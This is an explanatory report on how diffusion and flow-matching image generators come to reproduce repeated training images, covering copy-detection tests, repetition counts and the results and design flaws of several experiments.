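# Repeated Training Images and Localized Memorization in Image Generators

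## What does it mean for an image generator to memorize an image?

Image generators produce pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Many are diffusion models, which are neural networks that start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image remains. Most of their output is new, but they occasionally reproduce a training image almost unchanged, which researchers call memorization. The reproduced images are disproportionately ones that appeared many times in the training data. Memorization raises privacy and copyright problems because the training collections include photographs of individual people and copyrighted artwork. It is also relevant to how much these systems compose new pictures rather than retrieve existing ones.

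One way to study the effect is to deliberately repeat only a few training images and see which images the model reproduces. Interpreting the results requires care about what counts as a copy and what counts as a repeat, and it helps to know first how the models work.

### Training and generation

Training consists of one exercise, done millions of times. The training program picks an image $x$ from the collection, picks a noise level, and mixes random noise into every pixel. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the result as

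$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution and $t$ runs from 0 to $T$. The coefficient $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 along the way, so $x_0$ is the clean image and $x_T$ is pure noise. The network $f$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error $\|\varepsilon-f(x_t,t)\|^2$, and after every batch of images the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce that loss. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the image, so a network that predicts noise is in effect a denoiser.

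At high noise levels many different clean images could lie behind the same noisy picture. Squared error then favours a compromise: the best prediction is the average of all the candidates, each weighted by its probability. For a noisy picture $y=x_0+\sigma\varepsilon$, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, write the best denoiser as

$$D_\sigma(y)=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid y]=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y),$$

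where $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of the data after blurring with noise of strength $\sigma$. The gradient on the right, which the literature calls the score, gives the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. If the only candidates are the images of a finite training set, the exact minimizer of the loss generates nothing except training images, as Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, point out. Trained networks usually stay some way short of it.

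To generate a picture, the program starts with pure random noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each step removes part of the predicted noise and, in the standard version, adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise. The last step leaves a clean image. The program doesn't use any training images during this procedure, so if it produces a copy of one, the information must have come from the network's parameters.

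Flow matching is a similar method. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)\varepsilon+tx$, with $t$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image). The network predicts the velocity $x-\varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image. Generation follows the predicted velocity in short steps, with 50 steps in the paper's main experiments on repetition. The loss is again a squared error, and its exact minimizer on a finite training set also reproduces the training samples.

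Either kind of model may also take a condition as input. A class-conditional model receives a label such as "dog" together with the noisy picture, and a text-to-image model receives a numerical encoding of a caption. An unconditional model receives neither, so the user cannot choose what it generates.

### Memorization, generalization and the word "local"

In this report, an image generator memorizes a training image if it can reproduce the image closely enough for an observer to recognize a copy. It generalizes if it produces new images that fit the distribution of the training data. This meaning of memorization is narrower than the everyday one. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable likeness, but Nasr and colleagues do not count it as memorized because it is far from every individual training photograph. They count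 an image $x$ as memorized if an algorithm that is not given $x$ can obtain from the model an image $\hat{x}$ with distance $\ell(x,\hat{x})\le\delta$. A second version of the definition also requires that the training set contain at most $k$ near-copies of $x$, which separates copying a rare image from copying a widely duplicated one.

These definitions concern output. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues note in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that a network can carry enough traces of a training image for a test to establish that the image was in the training set, yet never generate it spontaneously. They also observe that the field has no universally accepted definition of memorization, and later work has not settled the matter.

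Memorization is global when it extends across the whole training set. Gu and colleagues produced it by training a standard diffusion model on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a research collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. After up to 40,000 passes over those images, more than 90% of the model's outputs were copies. When they used all 50,000 images and a tenth as many passes, they found no copies among 10,000 generated pictures. These results suggest that a model as a whole either memorizes or generalizes, and Yoon, Choi and colleagues call the two mutually exclusive in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*.

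Localized memorization does not fit that dichotomy, at least for whole models, because the generator copies a small part of the training set and generalizes over the rest. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, regard this as the more realistic case, with memorization "localized rather than global" and concentrated in repeated or overexposed samples. Repetition is not the only possible cause. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, also find that the same model produces both copies and new images, and they trace the copies to training images with few similar neighbours. The dichotomy may still hold for individual images, with the model either copying an image or generalizing around it.

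In all of this, "localized" refers to a place in the data. Two other uses of the word are common enough to cause confusion:

- Copying can be confined to part of a picture. Somepalli and colleagues count a generated image as replication if it contains one object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. López Amado and colleagues study training images that Stable Diffusion reproduces only in part, such as a bedroom whose furnishings persist while the pattern on the bedsheet changes, and they use the phrase "localized memorization" for exactly this.
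- Storage can be confined to part of the network. Yin and colleagues cite work by Hintersdorf and others from 2024 that searches for the neurons responsible for memorization and deactivates them.

None of the three definitions implies another. Even if a generator copied two hundred repeated images in full, the parameters responsible could be grouped together in the network or spread across it.

### Tests for a copy

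A generated image is a copy when its nearest training image is unusually close compared with the others. A cutoff on the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training image is not enough, because plain pictures lie close to many training images at once. When Nasr and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, even a very strict cutoff, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly returned plain blue skies and green landscapes. In one of their cases, the generated image was not a copy even though the nearest training image was only 0.06 away, because many others were just as close. Another generated image was a copy, with the nearest training image 0.07 away and almost all the rest beyond 0.2.

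The distance-ratio test turns this into a rule. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from a generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The image counts as a copy if

$$r=\frac{d_1}{d_2}<\frac13 .$$

Gu and colleagues take the rule from Yoon and colleagues and describe one-third as an empirical threshold that agrees well with human judgement, but it is still a convention. *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) uses the looser condition $1.82\,d_1<d_2$, or $d_1/d_2$ below about 0.55. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) takes the second neighbour only from the same class, because the second-nearest neighbour of some car images might otherwise be a deer.

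Suppose images have four pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 10, and the training set holds $A=(8,2,5,9)$ and $B=(2,6,1,3)$. A generator produces $(7,2,5,8)$. Its distance to $A$ is $\sqrt{1+0+0+1}\approx1.41$, and its distance to $B$ is $\sqrt{25+16+16+25}\approx9.06$. The ratio of these distances is 0.16, so the image counts as a copy of $A$. A second output, $(6,4,3,7)$, lies 4.00 from $A$ and 6.32 from $B$. Its ratio is 0.63, so it counts as new.

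If $A$ occurs five times in the training set and we compare the first output with every row, the two nearest training images are both copies of $A$, at distance 1.41. The ratio rises to 1 and the test reports no copy, although neither the output nor the picture it copies has changed. A near-duplicate has almost the same effect. If $A$ occurs once and the set also contains $A'=(8,2,6,9)$, at distance 1.73, the ratio is 0.82. This error is especially serious in an experiment on repetition, because the test misses copies of repeated images but still detects copies of unrepeated ones.

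The remedy is to remove duplicates from the reference set, the list of images the test compares against, even if the model trained on those duplicates. *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* does this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that contains duplicates, by dropping images that lie within a fixed distance of one another before the search. Nasr and colleagues replace $d_2$ with half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. This reduces the problem, but when an image occurs more than 50 times, all 50 neighbours are copies of it. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a distance ratio could not distinguish the models being compared on CIFAR-10. A two-stage search with manual checking then found copies of images that recur in the training set, two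 of them more than 50 times. A natural explanation for the first result would be that the ratio misses copies of repeated images.

Another family of tests compares images through a neural network. SSCD, short for Self-Supervised Copy Detection, is a network whose training includes many strong alterations of its input pictures, so that an image and its altered versions receive similar lists of numbers. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the list that belongs to image $x$, the similarity of a generated image to the training set is

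$$s(x)=\max_i \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x_i)\|},$$

the highest cosine similarity with any training image $x_i$. Repeats do no harm here, because listing the same image five times leaves the maximum where it was. The cutoff, though, is again a choice. Jiang and Zou call anything above 0.6 a copy, and also report the 95th percentile of similarity so that less hangs on that number. Somepalli and colleagues drew the Stable Diffusion matches they display from images scoring above 0.5. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) discards ambiguous cases before labelling the rest.

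The measured rate of copying can differ several-fold depending on the test. For one model trained on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Jiang and Zou measured 4.88% copies with the distance ratio and 21.68% with SSCD. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) proposes replacing neighbour comparisons with a score for how much the model's probability density near an image depends on whether that image was in the training data, because neighbour comparisons may reveal global memorization but are less suited to single images.

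Once a test has labelled each output, there are two ways to add up the results. The copying rate is the share of generated images that are copies. For $M$ generated images $y_1,\dots,y_M$,

$$\text{copying rate}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\,y_j\text{ is a copy}\,],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The extraction rate starts from a specified set $\mathcal T$ of training images and asks what share of them the generator copied at least once:

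$$\text{extraction rate}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal T}\mathbf 1[\,\text{some } y_j \text{ is a copy of } x\,].$$

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) notes that a copying rate does not count the distinct training images copied. A rate of 30% could come from one image copied many times or thousands copied once each. An overall rate can also obscure differences between classes. Jiang and Zou's CIFAR-10 model with repeated classes has an overall rate of 13.91%, but the rate is 74.54% in the repeated classes and zero in the others.

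The extraction rate depends heavily on how many images one generates. If each output has a chance $p$ of copying a given image, the chance of at least one copy in $M$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^M$. With $p$ at one in a thousand and $M=2{,}000$, that is 86%. False matches accumulate in the same way. Yin and colleagues tested their detector on images the model had never trained on. The chance of a false match was about 0.0015% per generated image, but after 2,000 generated images per class, the detector had counted roughly 3% of these images as "extracted". An extraction rate of a few percent in that set-up therefore can't be distinguished from zero.

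### What counts as a repeat

The repetition count of an image, written $m$ or $k$, is the number of times it occurs in the training set. Each occurrence is a separate training row, so a repeated image adds several rows but only one distinct image. Yin and colleagues build two backgrounds that both have 400 rows per class but differ greatly in variety. One has 400 distinct images per class, and the other has 25 images that each occur 16 times.

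López Amado and colleagues took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and chose eight images for each of the repetition counts 2, 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, where the count $m$ includes the original occurrence. The number of distinct images stayed at 50,000, but the number of rows rose to 62,616, so an image with $m=800$ makes up 1.28% of the rows. Other descriptions of repetition are less clear. The CIFAR-10 model in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* has 100 images "replicated" 50 times, which adds 5,000 rows to the original 50,000, so each of those images occurs 51 times. The extra occurrence hardly matters at that count, but it does when an image occurs only two or three times.

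Near-duplicates, which are slightly altered versions of an image (for example resized, cropped or recoloured), make the count even less certain. Nasr and colleagues warn that searching only for bit-for-bit identical files would badly undercount the duplication in web data, so they look for images with very similar encodings from CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a common form. Small research collections such as CIFAR-10 also contain near-duplicates. López Amado and colleagues set aside the 5% of CIFAR-10 images with the closest neighbours before choosing which images to repeat and which to treat as unrepeated, because an image counted once might otherwise have appeared more often in effect. Near-duplicates also complicate the tests, since every extra version in the reference set is another chance for a match. Yin and colleagues therefore included comparisons that allow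 only one reference version per image.

Finally, repeating an image in the training set differs from making more passes over the data, also called epochs. A model trains on an image four times if it goes once through a set with four copies, or four times through a set with one copy. In the second case, though, it also trains on every other image four times, so the image's share of the training does not grow. More passes can produce memorization even when no image is repeated in the set. In *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues distinguish an early time in training when good images appear from a later time after which memorization begins.

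Experiments seldom hold all these quantities fixed. López Amado and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with 128 images per step, or 64 million presentations. That is about 1,020 passes over 62,616 rows, compared with 1,280 passes for the comparison model without repeats. An unrepeated image was therefore presented 20% fewer times than in the comparison model, while an image with $m=800$ was presented more than 800,000 times. Adding repeats under a fixed training budget means the other images are presented less often, which by itself could make the unrepeated images look less prone to memorization.

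## What happens when only a few classes or images are repeated in training?

A model trained on a few repeated images and many unrepeated ones tends to copy the repeated images and otherwise generate new ones. Several research groups have found this pattern in models they trained to study it. The cause is harder to establish because experiments that repeat images usually change something else too, such as the number of different images in a class.

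The idea that one model could memorize some classes and generalize on others is older than most of these experiments. In their 2023 workshop paper, Yoon and colleagues explained generalization as a failure to memorize, which happens when the training set is large and the network comparatively narrow. According to Gu and colleagues, Yoon's group also hypothesized that the split between memorizing and generalizing "may manifest at the level of classes". A model might then memorize a class with few training images while generalizing on a class with many. In this form, the hypothesis concerns the amount of data and doesn't address repetition.

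### The class-repetition design

Jiang and Zou tested the class-level pattern directly by repeating images from a few classes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained a diffusion model, the "teacher," with a widely used recipe called EDM. They later trained a faster "student" model to imitate the teacher, and the student copied less. They did not use data augmentation, the random flips and other changes often made to training images, because altered versions would make it less clear what counts as a copy.

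The training set drawn from CIFAR-10 contained 50 images from each of classes 0 and 1 (airplanes and automobiles), with each image included five times. It also contained 1,000 images from the other eight classes, each included once. The training set drawn from ImageNet contained five images from each of 50 classes, with each image included ten times. It also contained 50 images from each of the remaining 950 classes, each included once.

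In the ImageNet training set, the repeated classes contribute $50\times5\times10=2{,}500$ rows and the others contribute $950\times50=47{,}500$, for a total of 50,000 rows and 47,750 distinct images. The size of the CIFAR-10 training set is less certain because Jiang and Zou's wording is ambiguous. The set has 1,500 rows if 1,000 is the total number of unrepeated images, or about 125 per class, and 8,500 rows if 1,000 is the number from each class.

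| | Classes | Distinct images per class | Occurrences of each image | Rows per class | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, repeated | 2 | 50 | 5 | 250 | 74.54% |
| CIFAR-10, unrepeated | 8 | 125 or 1,000 | 1 | 125 or 1,000 | 0 |
| ImageNet, repeated | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 7.35% |
| ImageNet, unrepeated | 950 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

The last column gives the share of the teacher's outputs that count as copies, meaning their SSCD similarity is above 0.6. In both collections, all the copies fall in the repeated classes. The zeros for the unrepeated classes don't depend on the exact cutoff, because the 95th percentile of similarity in those classes is 0.478 for CIFAR-10 and 0.231 for ImageNet.

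The ImageNet figure of 7.35% is more sensitive to the 0.6 cutoff. The 95th percentile in the repeated classes is 0.637, so 5% of the outputs score above that and another 2.35% score between 0.6 and 0.637. Nearly a third of the counted copies therefore lie just above the cutoff. Similarity is still far higher in these classes than in the unrepeated ones, and that difference doesn't depend on the cutoff.

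Ten occurrences led to much less copying than five, but we can learn little about the effect of the repetition count from this comparison because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the kind of picture and the size of the training set. One repeated ImageNet image makes up 0.02% of the rows, while one repeated CIFAR-10 image makes up either 0.33% or 0.06%, depending on the reading.

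The CIFAR-10 rate is also uncertain because it may depend on how each output was assigned a class. The ImageNet model receives a class label, so the class of each output is known. Jiang and Zou's other CIFAR-10 models are unconditional, and if this one is too, its outputs had to be classified after generation. Dividing the overall rate of 13.91% by 74.54% gives 18.7%, so a little under a fifth of the outputs counted as airplanes or automobiles. This is close to two classes in ten, but it doesn't match the share of rows on either reading (33% or 6%). If each output was given the class of its nearest training image, a new picture of an airplane that most resembled a training image of a bird would be left out of the airplane count, while a copy of a training airplane would stay in. The rate for the repeated classes would then be too high.

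### How an average hides the copying

Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the teacher's copying rate is only 0.37%. Suppose someone generates 10,000 images, ten for each class. The 50 repeated classes account for 500 of them, and 7.35% of 500 is about 37 copies. The other 9,500 images contain none. The overall rate is

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000}\times7.35\%+\frac{950}{1{,}000}\times0\%\approx0.37\%.$$

The copying is also not apparent in the overall 95th percentile, which is meant to reflect the most similar outputs. It is 0.250, barely above the 0.231 of the unrepeated classes, because the repeated classes make up exactly 5% of the outputs. If those outputs are mostly the highest-scoring ones, nearly all of them lie above the 95th percentile, and their exact scores don't affect its value. Similarity reaches 0.6 only at about the 99.6th percentile.

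On CIFAR-10, the repeated classes make up a larger share of the outputs, and the overall 95th percentile of 0.826 does reveal a problem. But even the rate by class doesn't show how many of the repeated images the model copied. The 74.54% could come from all 100 of them or from far fewer.

### Comparison with small training sets

Jiang and Zou also found copying in runs without deliberate repetition. They trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 with 3,000 to 6,000 images, and between 17.65% and 21.68% of the outputs were copies by the SSCD test. On ImageNet subsets of 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 images, the rates were 17.4%, 30.25% and 18.57%. Memorization in these runs is global in the sense that no group of images was deliberately shown more often than the others, but the rates alone don't establish that the copies were spread evenly over the training set.

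Compared with these figures, the overall rate of 13.91% in the CIFAR-10 repetition experiment looks like a slightly milder case of the same effect. Only the breakdown by class distinguishes the two. On ImageNet, training on the small subsets led to more than twice as much copying as Jiang and Zou found even in the repeated classes. Copying can therefore occur without repetition, and a shortage of training images can increase it more than including each image ten times.

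The comparison also makes the zero copying rate for the unrepeated CIFAR-10 classes rather surprising. If those classes had only 1,000 images in total, the model copied none of them, while a model trained on 3,000 unrepeated images produced 21.68% copies. If they had 1,000 images each, the total was 8,000, and a low rate is more plausible. But increasing the number of images from 3,000 to 6,000 only reduced the rate from 21.68% to 17.65%, so a fall to zero at 8,000 would still be abrupt.

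Differences in training probably account for part of this. For the runs on small subsets, Jiang and Zou compared teachers and students of similar image quality, so the rates at different sizes don't form a clean series. Network size and training time matter a great deal as well. On 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, a narrow network copied in fewer than 0.1% of its outputs after 400,000 training steps. A network three times as wide reached 57.34% after 1.5 million steps. (Jiang and Zou changed the width and the number of steps together, so these two runs don't separate their effects.)

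The generation procedure may matter too. In a further comparison, Jiang and Zou added fresh noise during generation, and 32% to 40% of the outputs from teachers trained on 3,000 to 6,000 images were copies. The finding of zero copies from the unrepeated classes comes from one network after one amount of training, so a larger or longer-trained network might have copied from those classes as well.

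### Repeated images in other models

A separate experiment supports the idea that a single model can both copy training images and generate new ones. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an EDM model on CIFAR-10 with a duplicated subset and measured how similar each generated image was to the training set. The similarities formed two peaks, one for near-copies and one for new images. They attribute the near-copy peak to the duplicated images and report similar behaviour in a different type of diffusion network trained on part of ImageNet. They also prove that a simple two-layer denoiser has a solution that stores the duplicates and generalizes on the rest.

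If repetition pulled every output a little closer to the training data, one would expect the histogram of similarities to have a single peak shifted upwards, rather than two peaks. But the histogram doesn't show which training images are behind each peak, so it is weaker evidence about where memorization occurs than Jiang and Zou's separate rates for repeated and unrepeated classes.

Zhang and colleagues also found a difference between copies and new images inside the network. They added a little noise to a generated image, passed it through the model and recorded the activity of an intermediate layer. Copies tended to produce a few very large values, while new images produced more even activity. Using only the standard deviation of these values, they identified 98.4% of the copies on CIFAR-10 while mislabelling 1% of the new images. The test was easy because it used 100 images with an SSCD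 similarity above 0.9 and 100 with a similarity below 0.5, and left out everything in between.

With a cutoff of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the share of outputs counted as copies in Jiang and Zou's repeated CIFAR-10 classes would fall from 74.54% to less than 5%, since the 95th percentile of similarity there is 0.898. About 70% of the outputs in those classes therefore score between 0.6 and 0.9, which is the range Zhang and colleagues left out, if the two groups computed SSCD in the same way. Many of Jiang and Zou's "copies" may be recognizable versions of a training image rather than near-exact reproductions, but they are still far more similar to training images than outputs in the unrepeated classes are.

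Jiang and Zou also tested a text-to-image model. They took Stable Diffusion v1.5, already trained on a large web collection, and trained it further on 200 image-prompt pairs, each repeated ten times. To preserve the model's general ability, they added 600, 800 or 1,000 unrepeated pairs from COCO, a research collection of captioned everyday photographs. The 200 repeated pairs filled 2,000 rows, so they still made up most of the training set. The last three columns of the table give the SSCD similarity of the outputs to the training images.

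| COCO pairs added | Share of rows that are repeats | Mean | 95th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 77% | 0.361 | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| 800 | 71% | 0.339 | 0.511 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.300 | 0.476 | 0.627 |

These results are much weaker evidence for localized memorization. With 800 added pairs, no output reached the 0.6 cutoff that Jiang and Zou use for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 600 or 1,000 pairs, the highest score was just above it. The statistics also combine all the outputs, so they can't show whether the model treated the repeated pairs differently from the COCO pairs.

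The mean similarity falls as the number of COCO pairs grows. Extra variety may have discouraged copying, but the repeated pairs also made up a smaller share of the training. Over the same three settings, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell slightly from 0.227 to 0.213, so some of the drop in similarity could reflect a general change in the outputs.

Other experiments repeat individual images and leave the classes intact. López Amado and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and found that the model still generated well outside the copied images. They measured quality with FID, which compares the distribution of generated images with that of real ones and is lower for a closer match. The model's FID was 4.70 when they excluded the copies, compared with 3.90 for a model trained without repeats. It rose to 26.46 when they included the copies.

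*SolidMark* (2025) uses a larger design of this kind, training a text-to-image model on 200,000 random images from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images. It duplicates ten images 2,000 times, ten 1,000 times, a hundred 100 times and a thousand 10 times. These duplicates make up about 50,000 rows but come from only 1,120 distinct images. Those images can come from anywhere in the collection, whereas Jiang and Zou's repeats all belong to a few chosen classes.

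### Repetition and variety change together

The ImageNet experiment of Jiang and Zou has one clear strength. Every class has 50 rows, so the model trains equally often on every label, and the copying can't be due to some classes simply being more common. But equal rows create another problem. If a class has $n$ distinct images and each occurs $m$ times, its number of rows is

$$R=n\,m .$$

With $R$ fixed at 50, raising $m$ from 1 to 10 lowers $n$ from 50 to 5. The model therefore trains on each image in a repeated class ten times as often as on each image in the other classes, and it has only a tenth as many different images to learn that class from.

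Either difference could explain the result. Ten times as much training on an image might be enough for the model to store it, whatever else the class contains. Or five images may be too few for the model to learn what the class looks like in general, so it reproduces those images instead. The class-level hypothesis of Yoon and colleagues points to the second explanation, because it depends on how much data a class has. Jiang and Zou's own runs on small subsets also make the second explanation plausible, since those models copied heavily without deliberate repeats.

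Removing the repeats wouldn't isolate the effect of repetition, because it would also make each class label rarer. If each of the 50 classes kept its five images but included them only once, it would have five rows instead of 50. Any fall in copying could come from the lower repetition count or from the label being ten times rarer. Adding 45 unrepeated images to each repeated class would restore the variety but raise its number of rows to 95. A better approach is to repeat one target image and vary the other images of its class while keeping their number of rows fixed. Yin and colleagues did this with their two backgrounds of 400 rows per class.

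On CIFAR-10, the number of rows also differs between classes. The repeated classes, airplanes and automobiles, have 250 rows each, made from 50 distinct images. The other classes have about 125 rows each if the 1,000 unrepeated images are a total, or 1,000 each if that is the number per class. Airplanes and automobiles were therefore either about twice as common as each of the other classes or a quarter as common, and in both cases they had fewer distinct images.

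The choice of classes could also matter. Jiang and Zou repeated airplanes and automobiles and report no run that repeated a different pair. Merger and Goldt found that copying differs between CIFAR-10 classes even when no image is repeated, so some of the gap might have existed without the repetition. Such differences are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 74.54% versus zero, but they could affect its size. This is less of a problem for the ImageNet result because it averages over 50 repeated classes.

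López Amado and colleagues kept all 50,000 distinct CIFAR-10 images in the training set, so their experiment avoids the loss of variety. Their model still memorized images that occurred 800 times, which shows that repetition can cause copying even in a class with thousands of other pictures. However, Jiang and Zou used images that occurred only five or ten times, and at those counts the shortage of distinct images may have caused much of the copying.

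## How many repeats does it take before an image is copied?

The number of repeats it takes before a generator copies an image depends on the size of the training set, the length of training, the number of images generated and the definition of a copy. In the experiments that vary the repetition count, one model copied about a quarter of the images that occurred five times, and another copied almost none that occurred fewer than eight times. A third showed no clear sign of memorization even at 2,000 occurrences, although the test was very different.

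### From two to 800 occurrences

López Amado and colleagues repeated CIFAR-10 images from 2 to 800 times, the widest range for which there is a count of actual copies. They used eight images at each of eight repeat counts. They then generated 50,000 images and identified 16,605 of them (33%) as copies of a repeated image, using the 50-neighbour distance test from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

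The repeated images filled a smaller share of the training set:

$$\frac{8\times(2+8+25+50+100+200+400+800)}{62{,}616}=\frac{12{,}680}{62{,}616}\approx20\%.$$

Repeated images filled 20% of the training rows, so a model that had memorized its training set perfectly, and returned every row equally often, would produce them in 20% of its outputs. The trained model produced them in more than 30%, even though most of its other outputs were new pictures. Heavy repetition therefore made these images more common in the output than in the training data.

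However, López Amado and colleagues do not break the total of 16,605 down by repetition count, so we can learn very little from it about low counts. Images that occur 200 or more times make up 88% of the repeated rows and could account for nearly all the copies.

### A threshold of about eight

Their second experiment does give results by number of repeats. They started with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added pictures from four sources, ordered here from most to least like the base set: the CIFAR-10 test set, unrelated classes from the similar CIFAR-100 collection, photographs of house numbers, and handwritten digits with added colour. From each source, they included six images once, six twice, and six each at 4, 8, 16 and 32 copies, which brought the training set to 11,512 images, counting repeats. They also trained a second model on the same base set with different added images.

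To count as a copy, an output had to have a root-mean-square pixel distance below 0.07 from the nearest reference image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That distance also had to be less than 0.45 times the average distance to the next 50 images. None of the 100,000 outputs from each model matched an added image that the model had not trained on, so false matches are not a concern.

| Occurrences | Share of rows | Copies per 100,000 outputs if proportional to share | Copies per image observed |
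|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 9 | at most 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.017% | 17 | at most 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.035% | 35 | at most 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.069% | 69 | 1.3 to 13.6, depending on source |
| 16 | 0.139% | 139 | every image at least once |
| 32 | 0.278% | 278 | every image at least once |

The 0.25 must be an average over a group, since a single image can't appear 0.25 times. Each group has twelve images (six in each model), so the average corresponds to at most three copies. According to the paper's main text, no image with fewer than eight occurrences appeared at all, but the difference is too small to matter.

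Copying rises much faster than the repetition count. Doubling an image's occurrences from four to eight raised the average number of copies at least fivefold for every source. Images with eight occurrences still appeared far less often than their share of the training data would predict. Copying may therefore be less frequent than an image's share predicts at low counts and more frequent at high counts, although the evidence for each comes from models that differ in size and training.

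The threshold also depends on the number of images generated. At an average of 1.3 copies per 100,000 outputs, a given image has about a 73% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts the chance would be only 12%, and most of the images with eight occurrences from that source would have been missed. In a million attempts, an image copied an average of 0.25 times per 100,000 outputs would have a 92% chance of appearing, so the apparent threshold could fall to four occurrences or fewer.

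Larger searches find more copied images. In *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) found 99 CIFAR-10 training images among a million outputs of a standard model, whereas Gu and colleagues had found none among 10,000 outputs of their own model.

### Five occurrences among portraits

Ma and colleagues also varied the repetition count for photographs of faces. They trained latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of an image and then decode it. One training set had 2,500 celebrity portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection, and the other had 6,000 portraits from FFHQ, a collection of photographs from Flickr. In each set, they repeated a tenth of the images 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. They generated 10,000 images per model and counted how many training images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to at least one output.

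| Occurrences | CelebA-HQ images copied | Share of the 250 repeated | FFHQ images copied | Share of the 600 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 5 | 65 | 26% | 2 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 237 | 95% | 186 | 31% |
| 15 | 245 | 98% | 323 | 54% |
| 20 | 231 | 92% | 375 | 62.5% |

The percentages assume that all the copied images were repeated ones. This is likely, since the models trained without repeats copied nothing. The percentages are extraction rates, so they can't be compared directly with the 33% copying rate on CIFAR-10.

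Five occurrences were enough to make a quarter of the CelebA-HQ images extractable but had almost no effect on FFHQ. Ma and colleagues attribute FFHQ's greater resistance to its larger size. The experiments also differed in training length, with the CelebA-HQ models making 943 passes over the data by default and the FFHQ models making 446. The small drop in extraction between 15 and 20 occurrences on CelebA-HQ is probably variation between training runs.

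These counts are far below those found for Stable Diffusion. Yin and colleagues point out that most of the images an earlier study extracted from that model had at least a hundred near-duplicates.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small collection, can also produce close copies. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. They added 50 images to each collection and repeated each one 50 times. The average SSCD similarity between outputs and the corresponding repeated images was 0.93 for portraits and 0.76 for drawings of Pokémon characters. The Pokémon collection has about 800 images, so the repeated ones made up roughly three quarters of its training rows.

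Yu and colleagues then varied the number of repeats. With few repeats, the model may copy a different training image, which a comparison with only the repeated image would miss. They therefore also report the 95th percentile of similarity to the whole training set.

### Testing recall of a random shade

The tests so far can only detect a copy if the model happens to generate one. *SolidMark* introduces a test for individual images that avoids this problem:

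1. Before training, the researchers add a grey border to each image, with a random shade between 0 (black) and 1 (white).
2. After training, they give the model the picture and its caption without the border, and have it fill the border in.
3. They take the average brightness of the new border as the model's guess, and count the image as memorized if the guess is close enough to the original shade.

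The border's shade is unrelated to the picture, so a model can't infer it from the content. If the model gets the shades right more often than chance, it must have stored a link between pictures and their borders.

Chance plays a large role, though. If the guess and the true shade are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that they differ by at most $\delta$ is

$$2\delta-\delta^2 .$$

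A random guess would be correct 19% of the time at a tolerance of 0.1, about 10% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.005. In the main run, *SolidMark* trained a text-to-image model on 200,000 web images, repeating some of them 10 to 2,000 times and using the same shade on every copy of an image. The table gives the number of correct guesses, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| Repeats | Images tested | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.005 |
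|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 176 (190) | 91 (98) | 9 (10) |
| 100 | 100 | 30 (19) | 10 (10) | 2 (1) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 (1.9) | 2 (1.0) | 1 (0.1) |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4 (1.9) | 2 (1.0) | 0 (0.1) |

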